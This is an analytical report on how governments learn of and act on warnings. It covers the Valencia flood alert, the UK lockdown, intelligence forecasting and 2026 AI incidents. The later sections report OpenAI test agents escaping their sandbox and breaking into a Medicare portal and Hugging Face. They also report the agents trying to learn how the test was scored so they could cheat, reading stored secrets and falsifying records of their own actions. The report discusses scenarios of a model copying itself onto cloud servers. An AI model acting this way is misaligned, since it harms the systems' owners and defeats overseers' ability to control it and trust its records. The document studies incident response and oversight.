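Spain's regional governments are in charge of emergencies. The central government's weather agency, AEMET, and its authority for the Júcar river basin supply forecasts and measurements, and the region decides whether to warn the public. The environment ministry, MITECO (2024), published a detailed chronology of the day. It is responsible for both agencies, so it had an interest in showing that they had done their job. Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy director of emergencies and a career civil servant, described the same day in testimony that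 the Congreso de los Diputados (2026) published.

AEMET phoned the region's civil protection staff at 07:31, and five minutes later it issued a red warning, its highest level, for the southern coast of Valencia province. By 10:03 the warning covered much of the province, and AEMET was telling people to keep away from riverbeds and ravines. At 12:07 the river authority emailed the region about the Poyo ravine, a usually dry channel that runs through towns south-west of Valencia city. The ravine was carrying 264 cubic metres of water a second, enough to set off all three of its flow warnings.

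The flow then fell to 120 cubic metres a second and eventually to 28.7 at 15:50. By then the regional government was occupied with Utiel and Requena, two inland towns where the water had trapped people on their roofs, and it had called in the military emergency unit. At 14:44, however, the region's emergencies secretary, Emilio Argüeso, had written in a message that the ravines were about to collapse, according to Ara's *DANA judge's forceful ruling*.

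At 16:23 AEMET told the regional government by phone that a very slow-moving storm just west of Valencia city was dropping more than 100 mm of rain in an hour. Between 16:26 and 18:28 the river authority emailed seven automatic rain alerts for the Poyo ravine and the nearby town of Chiva, but it sent no message about the flow in the ravine from 16:13 to 18:43. The 18:43 email reported a flow of 1,686 cubic metres a second, which was 59 times the figure at 15:50 and meant the flow had doubled every 29 minutes on average.

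The region's emergency committee, the Cecopi, first met at about 17:10. Within minutes Suárez pointed out that the region could send a message to every mobile phone in an area, which he thought might help the people on the roofs. He raised the idea again when the Forata dam, on a different river, came under strain. At 18:05 the river authority declared that the dam might break and that it could not be sure of controlling the danger.

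Suárez drafted a short message telling people to get to high ground immediately. José Miguel Basset, a senior fire official, worried that it would start a stampede. At about 18:15 they had a milder version, which told people to stay at home and wait for further notices. Staff emailed it to the emergency control room at 18:38, but they had instructions not to send it to the public without authorisation from the director of the flood plan. At that stage of the emergency, the director was the regional interior minister, Salomé Pradas.

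The first alert reached phones at 20:11. Before then, Pradas had suspended the committee for about 45 minutes. Some political officials wanted to inform the mayors first and called a video meeting, which no mayor managed to join. At some point the committee also debated whether the director had the power to restrict people's movements. Ara's *The DANA judge* reports that, according to her call log, Pradas could not reach the regional president, Carlos Mazón, between 18:30 and 19:43.

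### What held up the alert

| Delay | Length | Most likely constraint |
|---|---|---|
| From the red warning to the committee's first meeting | 9 hours 34 minutes | Officials gave the warning too little weight |
| Between messages about the flow in the Poyo ravine | 2 hours 30 minutes | Missing information |
| From the first mention of a mass message to an agreed text | About 1 hour | Fear of causing alarm |
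| From the arrival of the text in the control room to the alert | 1 hour 33 minutes | Authority, and possibly incentives |

The delays overlap, and assigning each one to a cause is a matter of judgement. The gap in the flow messages is the best evidence that information was the problem. Pradas has argued that her government did not have enough information. Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas* reports that the investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, rejected that defence. The judge has a point, since the region had the rain alerts and the phone call about the storm. But someone in an already overloaded control room still had to work out what that rain would do to the ravine. Software that forecast the flow from rainfall could have filled much of the gap without a language model.

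Other information never reached the people in charge. Suárez said that the 112 emergency line took 19,000 calls that day and that staff had no time to sort them for the committee. The judge has described the committee's room as "a bubble isolated from the outside world". Its members said they were unaware of the emergency calls, AEMET's forecasts or the state of the ravines. They were concentrating on the dam, which did not break, while the Poyo ravine caused most of the deaths. An AI tool might have helped a great deal here. A system like Consult, which sorts replies to British consultations, could perhaps have grouped the calls by place and shown the result on a screen in the committee's room.

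El Cronista's *El tribunal superior valenciano rechaza investigar a Mazón* reports that the region's high court refused in March 2026 to investigate Mazón because he did not have the kind of legal duty to protect the victims that the criminal offence requires. Ruiz Tobarra then accepted that coordination was the job of the flood plan's directors, according to El Español's *La jueza acata la decisión del TSJCV* (2026). So Pradas did not need the president's approval to send the alert. The call log doesn't prove that she was waiting for it, but more than an hour of failed calls would be easier to explain if she was. Some politicians and lawyers have argued that Madrid should have declared a national emergency, but in Levante-EMV's *La jueza de la dana* (2026) the judge replies that the region already had the power to warn people.

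Of the constraints on acting on a warning, leaders' incentives are the hardest to demonstrate. A technical official also worried about causing alarm, so a politician's wish to protect a career doesn't fully explain that worry.

An earlier alert might also have given poor advice. The draft told people to stay at home, which the judge considers the wrong advice for anyone on a ground floor or in a garage (Marco, 2026, *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"*). It dealt with the dam and dropped Suárez's original line about high ground. Because the committee was focused on the wrong river, sending the draft at 18:38 would have removed the delay over authority but still left some people in danger.

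No trial has tested any of these findings. El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (2026) reports the judge's view that deaths could have been avoided if the two officials had done their jobs. Ara's *The role of Carlos Mazón on 29-O* (2026) reports that Mazón's lawyers deny that the late alert caused the deaths. Suárez said he could not know whether an alert at about 18:30 would have saved lives.

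### Britain's first lockdown

The British government had weeks rather than hours to respond to Covid-19, but its early information was worse. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear only by 13 March 2020 that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated. The government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

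Poor information may account for part of that week. If officials believed there were a quarter as many infections as there were, and infections doubled every three days, they would have been two doublings, or six days, behind the epidemic. Better surveillance could have given them a more accurate count, and AI tools could most plausibly help with this sort of task.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry blames a lack of urgency for the delay in the ten days after 13 March. Its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* adds that by the time governments first considered a mandatory lockdown, it was too late to avoid one. It also says that earlier advisory restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary, so the inquiry is criticising delay in general rather than too little compulsion.

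The 23,000 figure comes from a model by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as established fact. They are right that nobody can observe what would have happened, and the number is sensitive to the model's assumptions.

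The model's estimate is a 48% reduction in deaths, which implies about 48,000 deaths in the first wave. On the rough assumption that deaths in the wave were proportional to the number of infections when the lockdown began, infections would have grown by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.48), or 1.92, during the extra week, which is a doubling time of 7.4 days.

| Doubling time in the week before lockdown | Reduction in deaths | Deaths avoided |
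|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 70% | About 34,000 |
| 7.4 days | 48% | About 23,000 |
| 14 days | 29% | About 14,000 |

The answer depends mostly on how far people had already changed their behaviour after the advice of 16 March. The calculation also assumes that the lockdown stopped the growth, which some may doubt. Still, the week's delay mattered unless it did only a small fraction of the harm the inquiry estimated.

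### Forecasts that American intelligence agencies paid for and rarely used

Poor information and poor decisions are hard to separate in the Valencian and British cases. The American intelligence agencies are a clearer case because they paid for better forecasts, received them, and then made little use of them.

From 2010 to 2015, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, funded the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme, in which several research teams competed to find the best way of combining many people's forecasts of world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters to use base rates, put them into teams, and gave more weight to the forecasts of its most accurate members, known as superforecasters.

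The agencies also opened a prediction market on their classified network in 2010. Staff used points instead of money to trade contracts that rewarded the holder if an event happened. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020. ACE's forecasts were more accurate than the market's, and one disputed study found the market more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports.

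*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) examines why none of this changed the agencies' reporting. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market. No interviewee knew of an attempt to put ACE-style forecasts into a finished report, although the agencies did circulate the training material.

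One reason was that no organization was permanently responsible for running the market. The National Intelligence Council, which produces analysis for the whole intelligence community, ran it for a while and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's job is research, and its leaders decided that operating a finished system was someone else's responsibility, but no one else took it on.

Of the 25 people interviewed, 15 (60%) mentioned bureaucratic politics, such as the lack of professional reward for using the forecasts. Fourteen (56%) mentioned a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 12 (48%) said that people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only two said the tools were hard to use, and only two said the tools' methods were opaque.

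One interviewee thought mid-level officials feared a system that would record their mistakes. Another said important decisions rarely depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. Under the cost-loss rule, the difference matters whenever the threshold for acting lies between the two figures. But the forecasters had seldom told officials which decision a probability was supposed to affect.

These results weaken the case for AI forecasters, whose clearest advantages over human forecasters are speed and low cost. Those advantages would have helped with the difficulty that hardly anyone mentioned. But a language model can also supply an explanation, with sources, for every forecast, and one interviewee complained that readers got a number without the reasoning behind it. Busy officials may not read the explanations, however.

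The study has limits. The researchers knew many of the interviewees through earlier forecasting work. They also asked how to make future projects last, then inferred the obstacles from the answers. Someone who recommends a powerful sponsor may be describing what would help most now rather than what went wrong before.

Some of the agencies' doubt about accuracy was also reasonable. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) found the market more accurate than written intelligence reports. But the reports used phrases instead of numbers, so five analysts had to estimate the probabilities they implied. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) argued that the result did not yet establish the market's superiority, because some of the error attributed to the reports could have come from the five analysts' estimates.

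Even a well-established record may not persuade everyone. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a research review by the American foreign policy think tank fp21, describes an experiment in which forecasters received good advice from an algorithm. Those with national security experience were more likely to ignore it, and they ended up less accurate than those without.

The interviewees' favourite remedy was for a senior official to ask for the forecasts. One suggested putting some of them in the president's daily intelligence briefing, so that other offices would want to produce them too. Sixty per cent supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it, though others expected analysts to follow the rule only as a formality. Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that the National Intelligence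 Council planned to try crowd forecasting again.

RAND and Metaculus have since proposed integrated strategic forecasting, a way to make forecasts more relevant. Planners first agree with the officials concerned on the issue and period that matter to them. They then write several scenarios and identify the forces behind each one and the early signs that it is happening. Forecasters turn those signs into precise questions and prioritize those whose answers would be most useful. As the forecasts change, the planners revise the scenarios and brief the officials, ideally at the time of year when the officials are already making plans.

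This method addresses the complaint that forecasts were interesting but had no bearing on the day's decisions. AI could also greatly reduce the work a team would have to do to write hundreds of questions and keep them up to date. But the method is still exploratory, and it needs a senior official who wants the briefing, which the prediction market lacked.

### Why leaders may prefer to wait

Leaders have a further reason to neglect warnings if voters don't reward them for acting. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), using disaster spending and presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent money on disaster relief. It gained no detectable votes from spending on preparedness, although they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented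 about $15 of future damage.

The evidence comes from one country and concerns budgets, which are very different from a committee's decision about whether to send an alert that evening. It also cannot show what the politicians were thinking. But it suggests why a government might face an emergency with too few staff to sort incoming calls.

The cost-loss rule can show how similar incentives might affect the decision to send an alert. In this invented example, an alert costs the public 1 and prevents a loss of 100, so the public would want it whenever the probability of a flood is above 1%. The leader who sends it faces different costs: criticism worth 5 if no flood comes, and blame worth 20 if a flood comes and there was no alert. The leader does better by sending the alert only when

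20*p* > 5(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 20%.

When the forecast probability of a disaster is between 1% and 20%, the public wants an alert but the leader would rather wait. A better forecast that raises the probability from 5% to 15% would not change this leader's decision, but one that raises it from 15% to 60% would. Even a leader with poor incentives may therefore respond to information that is clear enough, but the signs of floods and epidemics tend to become clear late.

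### Deciding before the forecast arrives

A preset trigger deals with this by letting officials decide in advance, when things are calmer. It is a measurable condition that, once met, releases money or starts an action without a fresh decision. The best-known success was in Bangladesh in July 2020, when flood forecasts for the Jamuna river triggered the release of $5.2 million from the United Nations' emergency fund before the water peaked.

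The trigger had two stages. A forecast well over a week ahead was the signal for aid agencies to prepare, and a more reliable one about five days ahead was the signal to release the aid. The World Food Programme then sent roughly $53 by mobile phone to each of more than 23,000 households. A later evaluation led by the economist Ashley Pople found that households that received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than comparable households that did not. The evaluation mainly compared cash with no cash, so it is weaker evidence of how much the early timing helped.

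This is the strongest case for the view that a lack of information can limit a government's response. Because the agencies had already agreed on the threshold, the amount, the recipients and the source of the money, nobody needed courage to act in July. The forecast determined when help was sent, so a better forecast would have produced earlier or better-targeted help. Thailand's legal deadlines for investigating dangerous diseases may work similarly.

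Valencia had thresholds too, but they only triggered emails, and an official still had to decide what to do. The river authority's system sent an email whenever rainfall passed 30 mm in an hour or the flow in the ravine passed one of its three warning levels. If the highest flow warning had automatically alerted the towns downstream, people would have had the message at about 18:43, almost an hour and a half earlier than they did.

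The same rule would have sent an alert at 12:07, when the ravine first passed all three levels. The flow then dropped by nearly 90% over the afternoon. Some people would have moved to safety and stayed there. Others might have gone home and paid less attention to the evening alert, when the flow was six times as large as at noon. A rule based on rainfall could have given warning from 16:26, but with a threshold as low as 30 mm an hour, it might have raised false alarms in many ordinary storms.

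With a trigger, someone still has to make a difficult judgement in advance, choosing the threshold and accepting a certain number of false alarms. Choosing well requires a long record of measurements and floods to compare, so the method suits rivers much better than a threat that nobody has measured before. A trigger tied to one river also cannot release aid for a flood on another, just as a plan for the Forata dam was of little use to people beside the Poyo ravine.

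Triggers still depend on political will. A government must agree to one and set the money aside when nothing is wrong, and Healy and Malhotra found that voters do not reward this kind of spending. An official can also override a trigger when it is reached, unless the law or the contract prevents it. In Bangladesh an international fund supplied the money, which probably made the commitment easier.

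### Which constraints AI tools could loosen

AI tools could help most when information is missing or gets lost. In Valencia, they might have forecast the flow in the ravine during the two and a half hours without a reading, and sorted thousands of emergency calls that nobody had time to analyse. The committee would have received this information before the alert text was ready, while there was still time to change it.

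AI tools could do less about unclear authority. A legal search tool such as the British government's Lex could have found the rule on restricting people's movements in a few minutes. That might have ended one argument, but software could not have authorised the alert. It would have been cheaper and probably more effective to have a plan naming a deputy who could send the alert if the director was unavailable or had not decided within ten minutes.

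Disbelief and poor incentives are even harder to overcome, although proponents can reasonably reply that clear evidence helps create the will to act. The British government introduced restrictions three days after the true scale of the epidemic became clear, which is consistent with this view. The hypothetical leader also acts once the probability is high enough.

A forecast that is on the record can also change the leader's incentives. Suppose the leader knows that the public will later see the forecast, and that ignoring it would raise the blame for a missed flood from 20 to 95. The threshold for sending the alert then falls from a 20% chance of flooding to 5%. This works only if somebody keeps and publishes the record, and the American interviews suggest that officials may resist a tool because of that record.

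Valencia is the hardest case for the argument that clear evidence can create the will to act. At 18:43 the river authority emailed a report of an enormous and rising flow, but the alert did not go out for another 88 minutes. If the committee knew about the email, it had clear evidence and still did not act quickly. But software might have prevented the failure if the email sat unread while the committee discussed the dam. The committee's members say they did not know about the state of the ravines. This is hard to check because, according to a member of the congressional inquiry, nobody recorded the meeting.

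## How governments learned of the AI incidents of 2026

Another public body held the river reading that Valencia's emergency committee lacked, but in two AI incidents of 2026 a private company held the decisive records. In June an AI agent (a system that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser) opened non-public files on an Australian government website. The agent belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Australia found out 84 days later from an email OpenAI sent. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days but did not know whose agents they were.

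### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on a research task about public medical spending when its agent got into private files on a Medicare statistics website. OpenAI says the agent saw no personal health records. The dates below come mainly from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* and from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government gave parliament in November.

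| Date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has logged the breach by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address at Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email | 85 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 93 |
| 24 September | The breach is public, after the prime minister's speech to the United Nations | 98 |
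| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 110 |
| 10 November | The government accepts the findings of a rapid review | 145 |

OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for the first 55 days either. It found the record when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search its past training runs. Without that attack, OpenAI might have discovered the breach much later or not at all.

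OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. At the hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. OpenAI had an earlier chance to tell the government in person. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email.

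The government was slow too. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC, reports that the email took several days to reach Australia's cyber security centre. Officials then briefed a minister, and later the prime minister was told. This took nine of the 93 days before the news reached his office. The delay did little harm because the agent had long since finished, but it could do more if an email warned of an attack in progress.

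The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Altman about the delay, and his government began reviewing the breach and its own computer security. The federal police opened no criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI now reports incidents much faster. It monitors models in real time during tests and notifies the organisation concerned before fully understanding what happened. When an agent hacked a New South Wales government system around the end of September, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours. The improvement came from the company's own monitoring and a change in its policy, not from any government tool.

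### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them a research model it did not plan to release, when agents found flaws in a piece of supporting software and used them to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, estimates that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

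Most of the following dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The date when Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from the blogger Dubach's summary of the company's own timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a message board, and they let the test continue |
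| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
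| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Hugging Face took about two days to stop the attack and three more to disclose it. Law enforcement therefore knew about the attack by 16 July, but Hugging Face did not yet know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI took nine days from the break-in to work out that its own agents were responsible, and officials may have learned this only from its announcement on 21 July.

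OpenAI responded late less because it lacked alerts than because of how staff judged them. Staff correctly traced the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, to agents using the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the more serious discovery of 5 July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on these warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The failure resembles Valencia's, where people in one part of the organisation had information that never reached those who could act on it.

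Even after the alert of 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys to other systems, and took full control of one of OpenAI's machines. A government that joined the response only after an official had read a report would have been far too late to affect these events.

The dates on which OpenAI noticed something all come from OpenAI's own account. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and read the agents' reasoning, but they did not examine how the company handled the incident. OpenAI also chose the period they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except in cases it points out.

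The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR checked contained some falsified material, though always on a small scale. Transcripts alone could mislead an investigator, so logs from other systems and from victims are an important check. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of AI agents misbehaving. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data.

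### How AI helped the victims

AI appears to have helped Hugging Face detect and understand the intrusion. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts its security signals to separate real threats from noise, and a combination of those signals revealed the attack. Staff then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

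This is a company's account of its own success, and nobody ran the same analysis without AI for comparison. Faster detection also doesn't guarantee a faster response. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. That suggests the software may have detected something before anyone was there to respond.

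For the analysis, Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access.

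Hugging Face recommends that organisations prepare for incidents by testing and approving a model they can run on their own hardware. It has a commercial interest in downloadable models, but the advice is sensible for government agencies too. An agency that has practised only with a hosted assistant might discover during an attack that the assistant will not help.

Services Australia had no comparable success. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. AI has let developers search enormous records for other cases. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on using its models to help review about 50 petabytes of data. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. The Australian cases known by then involved at least five federal and state government websites. Anthropic,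 a rival developer, said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site.

### Which government tools could have saved time

Most of the tools that Forethought proposes would have had very little information to use. A forecasting system might have given a high probability that an AI agent would break into a website in 2026. That could have been a good reason to arrange reporting rules beforehand, but it would not have directed anyone to a Medicare portal in June. Software that analyses public sources could have found Hugging Face's disclosure within minutes on 16 July. The disclosure reported that an AI had carried out an attack, but it did not identify whose AI it was.

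Monitoring software on the government's own websites would have been more likely to help. The visits to the portal took place on Australian systems, where software like Hugging Face's might have detected that something was opening private files. If it had raised the alarm within two days, as happened at Hugging Face, Services Australia would have known about the breach 82 days sooner. The agency might still not have known who was responsible, but it could have fixed the security gap and passed the case to the cyber security centre without waiting for an email. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", so it was probably easier to detect than the attack on Hugging Face, provided the portal kept adequate logs.

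A shared database of attack evidence might have saved time in July. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. If Hugging Face had entered the server address in a government-run database on 16 July, and OpenAI's software had checked the database automatically, the companies might have discovered the link up to four days sooner. This assumes that Hugging Face had found the address by then.

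The nine-day delay inside the Australian government could have a much simpler remedy. Software could sort a public inbox and forward anything that looked like a security incident, but a published emergency number with someone to answer it could also prevent such a delay.

None of these tools would have shown Australia what OpenAI knew on 12 August, or let anyone outside OpenAI question the 27 June decision to continue the test. The limiting factor in this case was access to the company's records, which governments get through law or agreement. Officials need those records before better analytical tools can help them.

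### Who has to report an AI incident

At the time of the Medicare breach, OpenAI could choose whether to tell Australia. Europe and two American states have passed laws that limit this discretion for developers.

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models and suppliers of high-risk systems. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and has applied since August 2025. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a public benefit. Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before then. In the United States, California's SB 53, a law on frontier models (the most advanced ones), came into force in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

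| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | The authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
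| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. The EU defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary EU code for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to make a first report on them. But Article 55 of the AI Act applies to models on the European market, and it is unclear how far it covers tests of unreleased models.

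California's definition covers loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain thefts of a model that lead to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this significantly increases the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Medicare breach almost certainly falls outside this definition. The attack on Hugging Face is less clear because the agents tried to falsify their own records during a test of hacking, not of deception. OpenAI could argue that the risk of catastrophe did not increase.

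Even a law that clearly covered the Medicare breach would have removed only part of the delay, because the deadline normally runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, 14 days before the email. A 72-hour limit would have cut the delay by 26 days, and immediate notice would have cut it by 29. The other 55 days would have remained because they passed before OpenAI discovered the breach.

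A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives companies a reason not to look very hard. METR's investigators had a similar worry, that harsh findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. A law could offset the incentive not to look by requiring developers to monitor their tests, or by being more lenient with those that report promptly.

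These laws also require the report to go to a regulator in Europe or the United States, not to the organisation that an agent has broken into. A report to California's emergency office would not automatically have reached the Australian government. Ordinary data-breach laws help little because they mostly apply to the organisation that holds the data. In this case that was Services Australia, which did not know about the break-in.

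Reporting near misses could have made more difference to the July attack. By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of one of its internal systems. A 72-hour deadline that covered such events would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, the day OpenAI learned the rest of what had happened. But OpenAI's staff had the same facts and did not see how serious they were, so a regulator would have needed the expertise to reach a different conclusion and the power to stop the tests.

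Australia plans to go further than its current voluntary arrangement. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government will require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misbehaviour by their models, and will create a regulator that can evaluate models and impose large penalties. The government intends to introduce a bill in 2027. One of the rapid review's 18 recommendations would make it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its models. Companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties, but the government has not settled the deadline. OpenAI told the October hearing that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

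### The American Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It has 120 days to report, until 1 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, the Force will review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other AI incidents, then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal powers. The president may extend its work or move it to a permanent agency.

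Clayton's public position on new duties has shifted somewhat. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that on 30 September he argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harms from AI. By 17 October he was calling incident reporting a central priority, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the Force is considering making it mandatory. He gave the example of another government website, the State Department's, where Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications during tests between May and August. Clayton said the government had told Anthropic to help those affected fix their systems and to prevent a repeat.

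Liability law is no substitute for incident reporting, because a victim can sue only after learning who caused the harm. Services Australia would have had nobody to sue before 10 September. The Force's charter may also limit what it can achieve, because existing powers may not allow the government to demand reports from every developer. Congress would probably have to create a new reporting duty. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* reports that Trump has rejected calls for new regulation in favour of voluntary outside audits and stronger internal controls.

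Another objection is that the Force's two aims, keeping the United States ahead in AI and dealing with the risks, can conflict. Clayton defends combining them by pointing to aviation, where he says the government promoted both the industry and safety. The aviation example partly weakens his case, because Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties in 1996, after a fatal crash led critics to argue that it conflicted with safety. A separate agency also investigates American air accidents. A reporting office faces the same conflict if the officials who receive an alarming report are also responsible for keeping the company that sent it ahead of foreign rivals.

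## Plans and exercises for an AI system out of control

An incident report is useful only if the government that receives it can act on it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could still shut down its own agents, although it took more than five hours to begin doing so. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it, so a government might have to step in. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees of severity, from a deviation to a permanent loss of control. A government could learn from a poor response to a deviation, but it could not try again after a permanent loss of control.

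### What a plan has to settle

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful test case in which an unreleased model copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would detect this today, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult, and which legal powers would let it reach the cloud companies and order a shutdown. They can answer these questions without estimating how likely such an escape is.

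A plan therefore has to cover at least four functions: detecting the escape, attributing it (working out which system is responsible and who built or released it), containing it, and coordinating the agencies, companies and foreign governments involved.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, made an early case for planning for loss of control of an AI system. They examined the US government's readiness for three scenarios, including loss of control, and drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare for threats whose form and timing they don't know. In October 2025 Benjamin Boudreaux and three colleagues at RAND argued for a response plan specifically for loss of control and published an outline to get governments started. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), also from RAND, recommended better protection for model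 weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. An escaping system would need its weights to run a copy of itself elsewhere, so protecting them would also help contain it.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed the country's readiness for AI security incidents in September 2025. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the centre's report, which covers emergency powers, incident reporting and a national strategy for AI security.

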